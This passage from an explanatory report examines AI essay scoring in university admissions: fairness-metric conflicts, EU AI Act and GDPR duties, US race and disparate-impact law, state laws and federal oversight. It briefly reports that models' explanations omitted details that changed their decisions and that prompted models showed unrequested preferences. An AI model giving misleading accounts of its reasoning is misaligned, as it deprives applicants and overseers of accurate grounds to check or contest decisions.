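An audit can find that a model is fair by one standard and unfair by another. If the fee-waiver applicants in the example instead averaged 7.2 from the human readers and the others averaged 8, a model that reproduced the human scores exactly would treat applicants with the same human score equally. With a cut-off of 10, it would pass 8.1% of applicants with fee waivers and 15.9% of the others, a ratio of 0.51.

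The university could equalise the pass rates by lowering the cut-off for fee-waiver applicants to 9.2. Then a fee-waiver applicant with a 9.5 would pass, and an applicant with the same score but no fee waiver would not. As long as the groups' scores differ, the university cannot use a single cut-off and also have equal pass rates.

Using later success as the standard doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants. In each group, 80% of those who pass would graduate, as would 30% of those who fail, so the same result implies the same chance of graduating in either group.

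| | Other applicants | Fee-waiver applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 400 | 200 |
| Pass and would graduate | 320 | 160 |
| Fail but would graduate | 180 | 240 |
| Share of future graduates who pass | 64% | 40% |

Among applicants who would graduate, those with fee waivers are much less likely to pass than those without. If two groups have different graduation rates, but applicants with the same result (pass or fail) are equally likely to graduate in either group, then future graduates in the two groups can't have the same chance of passing unless all of them pass.

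A university has to choose between these aims, and should do so before the audit so that it isn't tempted to report whichever standard its model meets. Equal treatment of equally good applications is the better test of the software itself, because it separates the model's errors from differences that already existed. Unequal pass rates are a reason to reconsider what the score measures and how much it should count.

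The hiring guidelines contain a useful rule for that second question. If two selection methods serve the purpose about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. By the same rule, a university should drop marks for vocabulary if the essay score predicts graduation just as well without them and the gap between groups is smaller.

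## What the law requires and who checks

Very few laws in force in late 2026 specifically require a university to test an AI reader. The European Union has adopted detailed duties, but they don't take effect until December 2027. American universities have to follow general civil rights law, and the federal government has been narrowing what it enforces.

### Admissions software under the EU's AI Act

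The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems "intended to be used to determine access or admission" to education at any level, according to the legal text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

The Act exempts software that only does a narrow procedural task, prepares material for an assessment, improves work that a person has already completed, or looks for patterns in past decisions. The exemptions never apply to software that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance or reliability.

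An essay score would almost certainly not be exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies giving a score or ranking as more than a narrow task, and evaluating an individual case as more than preparation. Scoring an applicant's leadership is also clearly profiling. The table applies the draft to several uses of software in admissions.

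| Use of software | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Scoring or ranking essays | High-risk |
| Scoring essays as a check on a human reader | High-risk |
| Summarising essays or letters for a reader | Unclear |
| Translating documents, sorting files by programme, finding duplicates | Exempt |
| Reviewing a committee's decisions after it has made them | Exempt, unless it involves profiling |
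| Answering applicants' general questions | Not high-risk |

A university couldn't avoid the rules by having a person also read every essay, because human involvement doesn't change what the software is for. The draft exempts software that improves completed human work, but only if the improvements don't change anyone's position. A system like Virginia Tech's probably wouldn't qualify, because a large enough disagreement between the software and the human reader sends the essay to another reader, who may change the score.

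Summaries are harder to classify. The draft guidelines exempt software that extracts and organises information from applications, but not software that labels material as more or less useful to the person assessing it. A summary does both to some extent, because it organises information and has to leave out what seems less useful. The guidelines are only a draft, and the courts will ultimately decide how to interpret the Act.

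Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Caltech's faculty apparently judge applicants' enthusiasm themselves, but software that scored joy from an applicant's face or voice would probably be illegal in the EU.

### When the duties start

The EU's rules for high-risk admissions systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, in the amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

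Systems already in use on that date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many public universities, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private university could therefore start using an AI reader in 2027 and stay outside the rules until the design changed significantly. This gives it a reason not to improve the software. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

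One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A system that follows an official standard will be legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A university that wants to prepare now has no finished EU standard for testing a system's accuracy or bias.

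### What a university will have to do

A university's legal duties depend on whether it buys its AI reader or builds it. The European Commission's *Article 26* treats a buyer as a "deployer", which must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The university must also assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it uses one. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights, it must report the risk and stop using the system.

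Public universities and private bodies that provide public services will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk AI system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. A university would have to write down who could be harmed and how, but the requirement doesn't set a maximum gap between groups.

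A university that builds its own AI reader is also a "provider". It has to document the system, examine its data for bias, register it and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For admissions software, the provider does this check itself, so no outside body has to approve the system before the university uses it. National authorities can ask for the records later.

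A university that turns a general chatbot into an AI reader would probably count as a provider too. Under the 2026 amendments, the chatbot's developer must then help by sharing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the developer can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A university should check the terms before it builds anything, because the required documentation may be hard to produce without the developer's help.

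Rejected applicants will be able to ask what part a high-risk system played in the decision, under the right described in the European Commission's *Article 86*. The university shouldn't just pass on the model's own explanation, because in the experiments with invented applications, the models' explanations often left out details that had changed the decisions.

### Decisions made solely by software

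European data protection law already restricts some uses of an AI reader. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A university rejection probably has such effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent, but these exceptions require safeguards such as the right to have a person reconsider the decision.

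Article 22 also applies to automated decisions made without AI. Purdue's fixed requirements for grades and statement length removed most applications before any model processed them. A European university that rejected people this way, without anyone looking at their files, would have to justify it under the same rule.

A decision falls outside the rule only if a human is meaningfully involved. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Virginia Tech's essay readers would probably meet this standard, provided they give their own scores instead of copying the model's. A European university would find Purdue's process much harder to defend, because the coordinator had the authority to overrule the model but spent only seconds on each applicant and relied mainly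 on the model's quotations.

A university also can't rely on the fact that a person formally makes the final decision. The German company SCHUFA produces credit scores that banks use when deciding on loans. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, producing an essay score could be an automated decision if a committee nearly always follows the score. The test of human deference described in the previous section would help show whether a committee does so.

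The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about it, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human review on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including data on health, religion and ethnicity. Applicants often mention these in personal statements, and references may describe an illness, so a British university that let software reject people based on the whole file could easily fall under the stricter limits.

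### Race in essays after the 2023 ruling

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had discriminated illegally by considering applicants' race. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause applies to public universities. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin, applies to private universities that take federal money, as nearly all do.

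The ruling lets universities consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life. But any credit has to be for a quality or ability of that applicant, such as courage in facing discrimination. Universities can't use essays to bring back the preferences the Court banned.

This distinction is difficult to apply to a model. A human reader can explain that an essay about confronting a racist coach showed courage. A model may score the same essay highly because it describes courage, because it reveals the writer's race, or both. A university could test this by rewriting the essay so that the coach mocks the applicant's poverty or accent and the applicant responds the same way. If the rewritten versions of many such essays scored lower than the originals, the university would have to find out whether the model was rewarding race itself.

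Prompted models may have such preferences even if nobody asked for them, as several did in tests by Arcuschin and colleagues. The 2023 ruling doesn't settle whether a university that unknowingly used such a model would be discriminating intentionally. Courts usually require proof that an institution acted because of race, and knowing that a policy has unequal results isn't enough. But if a model infers race and scores people accordingly, a court might treat that as a racial classification, which doesn't require hostile intent.

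Models trained on admissions decisions from before the ruling could also use clues in the text to copy a preference that is now illegal. This effect seemed small at most at the selective university studied by Lee, Thymes and colleagues, but newer language models can extract more information from text than the word counts used in that study.

### Unintended gaps and federal enforcement

A rule has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. An essay score that rewards a style more common among white applicants could do this. For about 50 years, federal regulations under Title VI covered such effects as well as intentional discrimination.

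In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same the following June. Both rules implement an April 2025 executive order. Each federal department has its own Title VI regulations, and the Education Department's matter most to universities. But the order also told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority under any statute or regulation, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*.

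The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue under the disparate-impact regulations. An applicant whom a model underrates because of a proxy for race therefore has little chance of a remedy under Title VI without evidence of intentional discrimination. Some state civil rights laws offer more protection. EU and British law still prohibit unintentional (indirect) racial discrimination in education unless the institution can justify the practice.

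Federal policy still gives universities a reason to measure racial gaps. In July 2025 the attorney general recommended that organisations receiving federal money evaluate the racial impact of apparently neutral criteria. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes the tension between this recommendation and the December rule. The two are easier to reconcile if the government's main concern is hidden racial preferences. For example, the July guidance warns against asking applicants about obstacles they have overcome in a way that favours experiences tied to race.

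That warning could affect how universities write rubrics. An investigator might argue that Purdue's phrase "due to societal issues" favours essays about racism over essays about a parent's illness. A rubric that scored what the applicant learned from any serious difficulty would be easier to defend and probably fairer.

### Testing for race without scoring by race

A university needs data on applicants' race to test whether a model scores Black applicants too low, but it can't let the model or the readers use that data to decide whom to admit. American universities can usually do this by storing the data separately for the audit. The 2023 ruling restricts how race affects admission, but it doesn't forbid collecting data on race or using it to test a model.

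Correcting a bias is legally harder than finding it. Suppose an audit shows that a model scores Black applicants half a point too low. Adding half a point to each of their scores would correct the average, but it would almost certainly be illegal because it treats applicants differently by race. The university could instead stop awarding marks for vocabulary, or retrain the model on better ratings, and apply the new version to everyone.

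A university should test its model on old files and make any changes before the admissions season begins. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had broken employment law by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done better. The Court distinguished this from designing a fair test in advance. The case was about jobs, but it suggests that changing a model after testing it on old files is legally safer than discarding this year's scores because of their racial pattern.

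Current enforcement may also lead universities to worry more about a model that favors Black or Hispanic applicants than about one that penalizes them. An audit that found a preference could become evidence in a federal investigation, while one that found an unintended penalty would create little federal risk. Some universities may prefer not to run an audit at all, but they would then be unable to show that their model had neither problem.

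Income gaps don't raise the same legal difficulty, because federal law doesn't generally prohibit universities from considering an applicant's socioeconomic status. A university can compare the scores of applicants with and without fee waivers, and can also let readers or a model take hardship into account. But comparing scores this way may not reveal racial bias, because a model could treat the two groups alike and still penalise one racial group.

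EU law treats racial and ethnic origin as special categories of personal data. The amended AI Act allows organisations to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data, not let other parties see it, and delete it after correcting the bias. The ban on sharing could make it difficult to hire outside auditors, and early deletion could prevent a university from combining several years of data on a small group. Many European universities would first have to start asking applicants about their ethnicity.

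### State laws

No state law setting specific duties for AI in university admissions appears to be in force yet. Colorado's will probably be the first. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers software that "materially influences" important decisions in several areas, including "education enrollment or opportunity". Alston & Bird warn that the law's definitions overlap and that it may take further rules or court cases to clarify what it covers.

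Colorado's law replaces a stricter one from 2024 that never took effect. The state kept requirements to tell people about the software, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state dropped the requirement for impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

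The new version depends much more on individual applicants noticing a problem. An applicant who learns that an AI reader gave her essay a 6 can ask for a person to review it, but she can't see that applicants from her town scored half a point lower on average. The original law would have required the organisation using the software to look for such patterns.

Texas has had a broader AI law since January 2026. It bans developing or using AI, which could include admissions software, with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent. For most universities, the law probably adds little to existing civil rights law.

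### Questions from Congress

The request for federal information on AI in admissions came from Tim Walberg, the Republican who chairs the House Committee on Education and Workforce. In a letter dated 7 September 2026, he asked the Government Accountability Office three questions about admissions and colleges' own scholarships:

1. How do colleges use AI, and how widespread are these uses?
2. How do they monitor it to ensure that its outputs are accurate and treat applicants impartially?
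3. How do selected colleges identify and deal with applicants' use of AI, and how effective have they found these efforts?

The second question could produce the most useful new evidence, because universities that use AI readers have published so little about their tests. The office would need to ask for results, such as agreement between the model and human readers and average scores by group, because a description of colleges' procedures alone would add little to their existing assurances. The third question covers only selected colleges, so the answer may not show what is typical.

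Walberg hopes the answers will help determine "whether Congress should act" (Mitchell, 2026, *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*). The office doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

### AI in federal investigations

The Justice Department may also use AI to examine universities' decisions. In November 2026, Harmeet Dhillon said staff in its civil rights division were exploring the use of AI to analyse admissions data (*Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Dhillon, who had recently announced her resignation as head of the division, said she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities and that dozens were sending data every quarter. Until now, the division has relied on statisticians.

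Dhillon didn't say which tools the department might use or how. Using software only to organise records carries fairly small risks, but if a model judges whether applicants of different races had equally strong essays, its bias could change the result.

Suppose a university judges essays fairly, but the government's model scores Black applicants' essays too low. Among applicants with the same model score, the Black applicants will tend to have written better essays and be admitted more often, so the university will seem to favour them. If the model scores their essays too high, it could hide a real preference for them. The department would therefore need to test its model for the same errors that a university would look for in its AI reader.

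The department also may not get every university's files. It sued Harvard for admissions records, but a federal judge dismissed the case on 2 November because the government hadn't met procedural requirements.
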